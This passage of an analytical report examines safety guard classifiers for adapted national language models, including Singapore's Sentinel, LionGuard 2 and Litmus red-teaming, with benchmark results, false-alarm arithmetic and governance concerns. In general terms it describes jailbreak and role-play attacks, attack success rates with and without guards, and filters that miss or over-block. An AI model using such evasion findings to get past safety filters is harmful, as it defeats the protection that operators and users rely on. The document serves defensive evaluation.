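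These results come from the vendor, which used the corrective data to train the English guard. The multilingual version was trained on PolyGuard's data instead, so a developer should repeat the paired test in the local language before relying on that version. The test needs only a few hundred prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer checked by native speakers.

An output guard with this weakness adds very little protection to an adapted model. It flags answers to prompts that the input filter has probably already caught, and lets through harmful answers to prompts that look harmless.

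### Models with and without a guard

The most direct evidence comes from running the same model with and without a guard. Tasawong and colleagues did this on SEA-SafeguardBench with Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, using Llama Guard 3 in three ways. Input filtering replaced the model's answer with a fixed refusal if the guard flagged the prompt. An input warning let the model answer a flagged prompt but told it to be careful. Output refinement rewrote any response the guard flagged. They also simulated a perfect guard by using the correct labels.

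| Set-up | Gemma: safe responses | Gemma: prompts answered | Llama: safe responses | Llama: prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 91.5% | 79.2% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Input filtering, Llama Guard 3 | 96.8% | 61.8% | 95.0% | 61.6% |
| Input filtering, perfect guard | 97.4% | 54.6% | 95.6% | 54.3% |
| Warning, Llama Guard 3 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| Warning, perfect guard | 95.2% | 68.8% | 91.6% | 67.9% |
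| Warning and refinement, Llama Guard 3 | 95.2% | 69.3% | 93.4% | 68.4% |
| Warning and refinement, perfect guard | 99.7% | 68.8% | 98.0% | 69.0% |

Input filtering removed about two-thirds of the unsafe responses, reducing the rate from 8.5% to 3.2% for Gemma and from 14.6% to 5.0% for Llama. Llama with the filter was safer than Gemma without it, so the filter more than made up for the gap between the two models, but Gemma was still safer when both used the filter.

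Part of the fall in prompts answered comes from correct blocking, since many of the benchmark's prompts are harmful. The perfect guard blocked even more of these than Llama Guard 3 did. With the perfect guard filtering inputs, the rate of unsafe responses was still 2.6% for Gemma and 4.4% for Llama. Those responses presumably came from prompts that the benchmark counts as safe, which an input filter isn't supposed to block.

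Adding refinement to the warning should have dealt with these, but with Llama Guard 3 it raised the share of safe responses by only 0.5 points for Gemma and 2.0 for Llama, compared with 4.5 and 6.4 with the perfect guard. This fits Llama Guard 3's poor results on harmful responses to safe prompts. The perfect guard's results may be too high, though, because the benchmark has no human labels for newly written answers, so the simulation may have relied on the same automatic verdicts that produced the final score.

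The experiment's main weakness is how it judged whether answers were harmful. In their tests of chat models, Tasawong and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to general prompts, and Gemma 3 27B to judge answers to cultural prompts in local languages. If the filtering experiment used the same judges, a harmful answer that Llama Guard 3 can't recognise would get past it as a filter and then count as safe. The true number of harmful answers could be higher in every row. The results also give a single figure for each set-up, so an operator can't tell whether the filter helped as much in Burmese as in English.

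Neither of the two models was an adapted national model. Tasawong and colleagues did test SEA-LION models without a guard, and they were not consistently less safe than their base models. SEA-LION v4 gave safe responses 89.2% of the time on average, compared with 90.2% for Gemma 3 27B. For the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3, the rate was 91.4%, compared with 82.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. If Llama Guard 3 helped SEA-LION v4 as much as it helped Gemma, the gain would be much larger than the one-point loss.

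No published experiment appears to have tested an adapted national model with and without a guard on harmful prompts in its own language. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), the developers' paper on a family of Arabic models from Qatar, acknowledges that training can't guarantee safety and calls external filters indispensable. Fatehkia and colleagues report that Fanar's guard has an F1 of 0.84 on public safety tests. On a five-point scale of cultural fit, the guard's scores differ from people's ratings by 0.79 points on average, about as much as people differ from one another. These results measure the classifier alone and don't show how much the guard reduces the harmful text that Fanar's users see.

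English is a best case for filtering. Alotaibi and Ahmed put an 8-billion-parameter guard on the input and output of Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model they chose for its weak refusals. Their first kind of attack succeeded 74% of the time without the guard and 3% with it, so a good filter can make up for a great deal of missing refusal training. A second kind of attack, with one-thirtieth of the search budget, still got past the guard 19% of the time. People who try to evade a filter will find more gaps than tests with ordinary prompts reveal.

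*HyperSafe* (2026), another English comparison, measures the loss of refusals and the guard's misses separately. Fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% and 6.7% of the prompts on two tests and 53.6% on a third, BeaverTails. If the errors were independent, a filter that missed 6.7% would reduce a 31% rate of harmful answers to about 2%, which is within the original range, while one that missed 53.6% would reduce it only to about 17%. The same guard could therefore make up for the lost refusals on one set of prompts and fall far short on another.

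To settle the question for a national model, researchers would need to test the base model and the adapted model on the same local prompts, each with and without the guard. They should collect several answers to each prompt, since Zhang and colleagues found that models respond less predictably in languages with little training data. Native speakers should judge at least a sample of the answers, because automatic tools are a poor substitute in some languages. Azime and colleagues trained new refusal detectors for African languages that improved on existing ones by an average of 43.9%, which suggests that the older detectors were often wrong about whether a model had refused.

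### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

Harmful prompts make up half or more of many safety tests but are probably a small minority in a public service. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and an input filter has 75% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 prompts:

- 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 75 of them
- 9,900 are harmless, and the filter blocks 495 of them

Of the 570 prompts the filter blocks, 75 are harmful and 495 are harmless, so its precision is about 13%. If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, precision would fall to about 1.5%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 43% in the original example if recall stayed the same, which it usually doesn't.

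An operator whose model has lost refusals can lower the filter's threshold to catch more harmful requests, but the filter will then also flag more harmless prompts. In Karne's experiment, some requests got an answer in one wording but not in the bluntest one. Even when the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts, they missed more than a third of those requests on average.

If two filters each block 5% of harmless exchanges independently, users lose almost 10% of them. Real combinations can do worse than such estimates. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards one at a time and calculated that together they would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Their leakage estimates, also based on measurements of single safeguards, were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. An operator should therefore test the finished system, because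 the scores of its parts can understate both kinds of error.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested many pairings of models and defences and found that over-refusal depended on the pairing. Very cautious defences often refused safe prompts, while checks on the output, such as Llama Guard, gave a better balance. A false positive rate measured with one model may therefore not apply to another.

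Lenin and colleagues point out that the guard only provides a signal, and the application decides whether to stop the answer, replace it or send it to a person for review. Another option is the input warning that Tasawong and colleagues tried. It left more unsafe responses than blocking did, but both models answered about seven percentage points more of the prompts. When most flagged prompts are harmless, a warning avoids many needless refusals. But it works only if the model still responds to an instruction to be careful, and an adapted model may have lost some of that ability along with its refusals.

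### Models that run without the filter

Filtering can make up for lost refusals only if the operator runs a filter, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. The developer can publish a guard alongside the model, include it in the sample code and recommend it in the documentation, but can't make anyone use it.

One reply is that most people use a national model through a hosted service, such as a website or an app, where the operator controls the filters. This is probably true, since a model with tens of billions of parameters needs expensive hardware. The reply is a good one for accidental harm, because a teenager who asks a public chatbot about self-harm will get the protection the operator installed, whatever other people do with the weights.

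The reply is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a small number of people can cause much of the harm, and they have the most reason to avoid a filtered service. Hosting doesn't guarantee filtering either. A small company that builds an app on a downloaded model decides which guards to use, if any, and its users may not know what it chose.

Anyone who downloads a model also gets the refusals trained into it, so restoring lost refusals through training protects people who use the model without a filter. A determined user can remove the refusals, but that takes at least some further training, whereas leaving out a filter takes no work. People who download a model for ordinary purposes will usually keep the refusals it came with.

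The extra harm an unfiltered national model could do also depends on what other models are available. Someone who wants dangerous technical instructions in English can already choose among many open-weight models. An adapted model adds the most risk when the harm depends on fluency in the local language, as with a convincing scam message in Thai or abuse aimed at a local minority. General guards are often weakest on this kind of text, and if a developer relies on filtering alone, downloaded copies of the model have little protection against producing it.

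## Guardrail services run by governments

A government can put filters around the chatbots that its own agencies operate, though it can't make people who download its national model run one. Singapore does this through AI Guardian, a GovTech platform that includes Litmus, which tests chatbots before launch, and Sentinel, which filters their messages once people are using them. LionGuard 2 is one of Sentinel's filters.

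### Testing with Litmus

Litmus attacks a chatbot with adversarial prompts to find its weaknesses. According to GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026), the results help agencies decide which guards they need. GovTech divides the tests into four groups:

- security, mainly role-play prompts that try to talk the chatbot out of its safeguards
- undesirable content, such as hateful language or encouragement of self-harm
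- specialised advice, mainly medical
- politics, which covers national policies, elections and social issues such as equality

Litmus tests both the underlying model and the finished application. The United Nations Development Programme's *Responsible AI* (2025) explains that some risks appear only in a particular service or flow of conversation.

An agency could measure how many harmful answers Sentinel's filters stop by running Litmus on the same chatbot with Sentinel off and then on. Researchers still lack this comparison for adapted national models. GovTech doesn't appear to have published such results, and it doesn't state in its description of the tests whether they cover Malay, Tamil or Singlish.

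### How an agency calls Sentinel

The agency's application sends Sentinel a request over the internet with an access key, the text to check and the names of the filters to run. In the example in GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024), the text is "repeat water non-stop". All eight LionGuard scores are zero, the jailbreak filter's score is 0.98, and the off-topic filter's score is 0.29. Sentinel returns these scores, and the application's code determines what to do with them. According to Tan and colleagues, developers can also switch on LionGuard within an ordinary request to a language model.

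GovTech listed these filters while Sentinel was in closed beta:

| Filter | Text it checks | What it looks for | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | Prompts and responses | Harmful content in the Singapore context | Available |
| PromptGuard | Prompts | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Available |
| Off-Topic | Prompts | Requests outside the chatbot's purpose | Available |
| System-Prompt-Leakage | Responses | Substantive parts of the system prompt | Coming soon |
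| Cloak | Prompts and responses | Personal data | Direct integration coming soon |

GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* explains how some of these work. The off-topic filter compares a user's request with the chatbot's system prompt, so an agency doesn't have to list forbidden subjects. If the system prompt describes a housing assistant, a request for a chicken rice recipe should get a high off-topic score. A leakage check can count the words a response shares with the system prompt, or compare the meanings of the two texts. GovTech has since put a demonstration of its leakage filter online. It warns that small models such as PromptGuard, which has 86 million parameters, may miss attacks unlike those they were trained on.

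Cloak detects names, addresses and other personal data, partly so that agencies don't pass them to an outside company's language model. LionGuard 2 itself sends text to OpenAI to obtain embeddings, so personal data would stay within government only if the application ran Cloak before LionGuard 2 and removed what it found.

LionGuard 2's embedding step handles 250 tokens a second on a single processor, so a short question takes about a tenth of a second and a 300-token answer takes 1.2 seconds. Users would notice the delay if a chatbot held back each answer until the check finished. Total volume is less of a problem. VICA, the platform for Singapore's public chatbots, receives over 800,000 queries a month. If they arrived evenly, one processor could check about 800 tokens per query.

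### What the Playbook asks of officers

GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook* advises public officers to identify the risks at each stage of a system's life, test its outputs and install guards. Its chapter on guards recommends keeping them separate from the language model, using several layers, and choosing filters that can handle local language and the agency's own terms. It also advises officers to set thresholds to fit the service, and suggests favouring recall in healthcare, where a missed harm is serious, and precision in customer service, where needless blocking annoys people.

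The Playbook's example of a graded response is to log text that scores up to 0.33, warn the user between 0.34 and 0.66, and block anything higher. Taken literally, this would log every harmless message, since those score lowest. GovTech also cautions that most classifiers' scores are poorly calibrated, so the same cut-offs may mean different things for different filters. For example, a score of 0.7 may not be equally strong evidence from LionGuard and PromptGuard.

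The Playbook also suggests favouring precision in each filter and adding more filters to raise recall. This can work when the filters miss different things. LionGuard and PromptGuard together cover insults and jailbreaks, but PromptGuard is unlikely to catch a Tamil insult that LionGuard missed, because PromptGuard isn't designed to detect insults.

GovTech goes further and claims that if a guard detects unsuitable language with 95% accuracy, the whole system is at least 95% safe. Accuracy can't support this claim, because if 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful, a filter that lets every message through is still 95% accurate. The claim is more reasonable if "accuracy" means recall. An input filter that catches 95% of harmful prompts lets at most 5% of them reach the model, and the model may refuse some of those. But this holds only if users' messages resemble the test on which GovTech measured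 the 95%. A guard can perform much worse than usual when the language changes, as LionGuard 2 did on handwritten Tamil cases. The claim also leaves out harmful answers to harmless prompts.

### From closed beta to default

In December 2024, GovTech described Sentinel as unsuitable for production systems and planned a full service for 2025. GovTech's *Sentinel* page, last updated in May 2025, labels it a proof of concept. In August 2025, UNDP reported that agencies were piloting both Litmus and Sentinel. Tan and colleagues wrote in the same year that LionGuard 2 was in active use across internal government systems. Some of that use may therefore have been in pilots.

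GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (November 2025) advised agencies to test with Litmus and apply Sentinel before launch. Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that by April 2026, agencies could use PlatformAI, a shared platform for building AI applications, to reach language models with Sentinel built in, so they didn't have to install the filters themselves. GovTech's advice doesn't say that agencies building outside PlatformAI must use Sentinel.

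Accounts differ on what Sentinel checks. Thian describes it as focusing on prompts, while UNDP says it can also flag, block or modify responses. Agencies may have set Sentinel up in different ways, but the difference matters because checking only prompts would miss harmful answers to harmless prompts.

### Which models the filters protect

The publicly named models behind Singapore's government chatbots are mostly foreign and commercial. PlatformAI offers pre-approved commercial models. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reports that agencies can build applications with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the government's commercial cloud. Pair, the chatbot that civil servants use for writing and research, moved to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 2024, according to its developer, Open Government Products. A later GovInsider article, *An infrastructure-first approach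 as key to scaling public sector AI*, says Pair runs on Claude Sonnet 4. Neither source says whether Pair uses Sentinel.

The models behind the public chatbots are harder to identify. GovTech's *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)* reports that over 60 agencies run more than 100 chatbots on the platform, about four-fifths of them for the public. VICA combines older language processing with generative AI, and agencies can override a generated answer with one from their own list of frequently asked questions. GovTech's *VICA* page says the platform builds on technologies like Google's Dialogflow, and it lists chatbots for the water and environment agencies. GovTech doesn't name any generative model, and its description of VICA doesn't mention Sentinel.

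Some Singapore government agencies could be using an adapted national model. GovTech's *GovText Features & Roadmap* describes a shared service that gives agencies access to language models on cloud platforms or self-hosted systems, with guards as an added service. GovTech's *Large Language Models as a Service (LLMaas) for WOG* describes a service designed to handle data classified as Restricted (Sensitive Normal), which would be one reason to host a model locally. GovTech credits SEA-LION with making AI outputs suit Singapore's government context, but doesn't name a service that runs it. GovTech has released a "secure" version of SEA-LION v2.1, apparently the one that Lim and colleagues trained to refuse unsafe Singlish prompts, but the release doesn't show that any agency uses the model.

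Singapore has therefore mainly used its local guard with foreign models whose developers maintain their refusals. The guard can still help catch slang and local insults that those developers overlooked. But if a government replaced Claude with an adapted model with weaker refusals, the same filter would have to catch much more on its own, and Singapore's experience wouldn't show whether it could.

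GovTech designed Sentinel to work with any language model, and GovInsider describes being able to swap models as a strength of Pair's design. Swapping the model can still change how well the filters work, because over-refusal depends on the combination of model and defence. An agency should run Litmus again whenever it changes the model, even if the filters stay the same.

### When the assistant can act

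GovTech is also developing AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools for AI agents. HRD's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway* (2026) reports that some officers are testing it and that GovTech plans a wider release later in 2026. Automated checkers will look for offensive language in prompts and outputs. Other controls will stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that a registry will track who owns each agent and what it does.

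The additional controls are necessary because a text classifier checks only the wording of an instruction. An instruction to delete a folder contains nothing hateful or violent for LionGuard to flag, even if the folder holds the only copy of someone's benefits application. Filtering harmful language therefore addresses a smaller share of the possible failures for agents than for chatbots.

Some of the government's trials involve the languages in which guards are weakest. In June 2026, about 300 students at 10 schools were testing LangBuddy, a voice chatbot for practising Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, according to Migrant Times' *Singapore Builds Secure AI System for 150,000 Public Officers* (2026). The report doesn't specify LangBuddy's filters. If LangBuddy relied on LionGuard 2, its Tamil learners would have less protection than its Mandarin learners.

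### France, the UAE and the United States

A public chatbot can fail in ways that a harm filter doesn't address. The French state's digital agency developed a chatbot called Albert and piloted it in public service centres, where it gave unreliable answers. GovInsider reports that the government later decided not to extend it in its original form. A wrong answer about a pension claim can do damage even if it contains nothing that LionGuard 2 is meant to detect. GovTech's Playbook lists hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported answers, as a separate risk, and its section on detecting it was unfinished.

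The United Arab Emirates is a closer example of a national model in government service. GovInsider reports that the UAE government uses Jais 2, a model built around Arabic language, law and social norms. GovInsider doesn't say who filters the model's prompts and answers, so the example provides little information about guards.

The US General Services Administration sets up contracts through which agencies buy AI services from approved companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The government counted 3,611 uses of AI in 2025. GovInsider argues that practice varies because each agency applies government-wide policy according to its own capacity. Filtering could vary for the same reason. One agency might test its chatbot in Spanish, for example, while another relies on the vendor's filters.

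### One service for every agency

The main argument for a central service is that good filtering takes skills most agencies don't have. A small agency with one chatbot couldn't collect and label local data as LionGuard 2's developers did, and would probably install a general-purpose guard or no guard at all. With a shared service, GovTech can do the work once and give every agency the improved version. Tan and colleagues plan to use AI Guardian to monitor LionGuard's performance continuously and retrain it as language changes.

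A central team could also learn from attacks on any agency. If someone found wording that got past the safeguards on the tax agency's chatbot, GovTech could protect the housing agency's chatbot before anyone tried it there. With separate filters, each agency might have to discover the problem itself.

GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* for Sentinel describes one cloud service that supports many agencies. A mistake in the service can therefore affect all of them. If Sentinel went down, every application that depended on it would have to stop answering or answer without a filter. Stopping could shut down dozens of services at once, and answering without a filter would give an attacker a reason to overload Sentinel. Agencies could reduce this risk by keeping a local copy of LionGuard as a backup, since GovTech has released its weights.

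An update can also change an agency's policy without the agency doing anything. The Playbook's categories for the first LionGuard include sexual orientation among the grounds for hateful content. LionGuard 2's labelling instructions leave it out, so an agency that blocked hateful content but only logged insults could have started letting anti-gay slurs through when GovTech replaced the guard. To prevent this, GovTech could tell agencies about changed definitions in advance and let them keep the old version until they have tested the new one.

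Privacy is also a concern, because people may ask a government chatbot about debts, illness or violence at home. Tan and colleagues say that GovTech monitors use of the LionGuard service to identify abuse, but they don't say whether this involves keeping the text of messages. For Pair, GovTech says that outside cloud providers log no citizen data or sensitive government information. GovInsider makes the stronger claim that data stays within government systems, but neither statement limits what the government itself may keep.

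Some records are needed, however, to investigate wrongful blocks and measure false alarms. GovTech could keep scores and categories for all messages but the full text of only a small random sample, with personal data removed and a fixed deletion date. This would be enough to estimate error rates without building a searchable file of what each citizen had asked.

The remaining objection is that the state decides what its critics may say to it. GovTech describes Litmus's political tests as a way to keep chatbots neutral, which is a reasonable aim for a civil service. GovTech also restricts the service to government applications, which limits the harm because Sentinel doesn't control what people write on forums or to private chatbots. The danger would be greater if a government required private companies to use the same filter.

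Even a service with no political category can block criticism of the government. If someone asks a housing chatbot why the ministry cut a subsidy and whether the minister misled the public, the off-topic filter may block the question and log it only as an irrelevant request. Auditors who want to know whether a government filter suppresses criticism therefore need to read a sample of the off-topic blocks as well as those for hate speech.

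### What the government hasn't published

GovTech doesn't appear to have published any of the following about Sentinel:

- how many prompts and responses it blocks, in which categories and for which services
- how often it flags harmless text in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil
- whether users can appeal against a block, and how often they succeed
- incidents in which a harmful answer got past the filters, or in which Sentinel stopped working
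- how long it keeps citizens' messages and who can read them

GovTech promised a benchmarking report while Sentinel was in closed beta. GovTech does publish safety, robustness and fairness scores for language models on a site called RAI Bench, but these scores don't measure what happens in a live service.

Publishing monthly filter totals would be consistent with what the government already publishes about Pair. Open Government Products' *Pair* report card lists 94,559 monthly active users, an average satisfaction rating of 4.1 out of 5 and a monthly cost of $10.40 per active user. It also lists how much of their time the designer and each engineer spend on the product. Adding the number of blocked messages would reveal no more about individual users than these figures do.

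Without such numbers, a government's use of a guard is weak evidence that it works well. Agencies may have chosen Sentinel because it was free, came with PlatformAI or satisfied a security review. A lack of public scandals doesn't show that the filters are effective either. Suppose that one in 10,000 of VICA's 800,000 monthly queries is harmful and that the model complies with 5% of those. Without a filter, VICA would give four harmful answers a month. A filter that caught three-quarters of them would leave one. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice the difference, and might wrongly credit the filter with the model's own refusals.

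False alarms would be far more common. If the filter flagged 1% of harmless queries, it would block about 8,000 a month. Most of those users would probably rephrase their question, call the agency or give up, and few would know that a classifier had made a mistake. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of over-blocking, especially among people who write in a language the guard handles badly.

Press coverage mostly repeats the developers' test results, sometimes inaccurately. Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with seven other moderation systems on 16 public benchmarks and one internal test, and it didn't get the best score on all of them. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, wrongly reports that it matched or beat 16 other systems.

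GovTech could measure the effect on a low-risk service by having Sentinel score a random sample of messages without blocking any. Speakers of each language would then label some flagged and some unflagged messages, along with the chatbot's answers. Their labels would show the false alarm rate in Tamil as well as in English, and how many harmful answers the chatbot gives without the filter.
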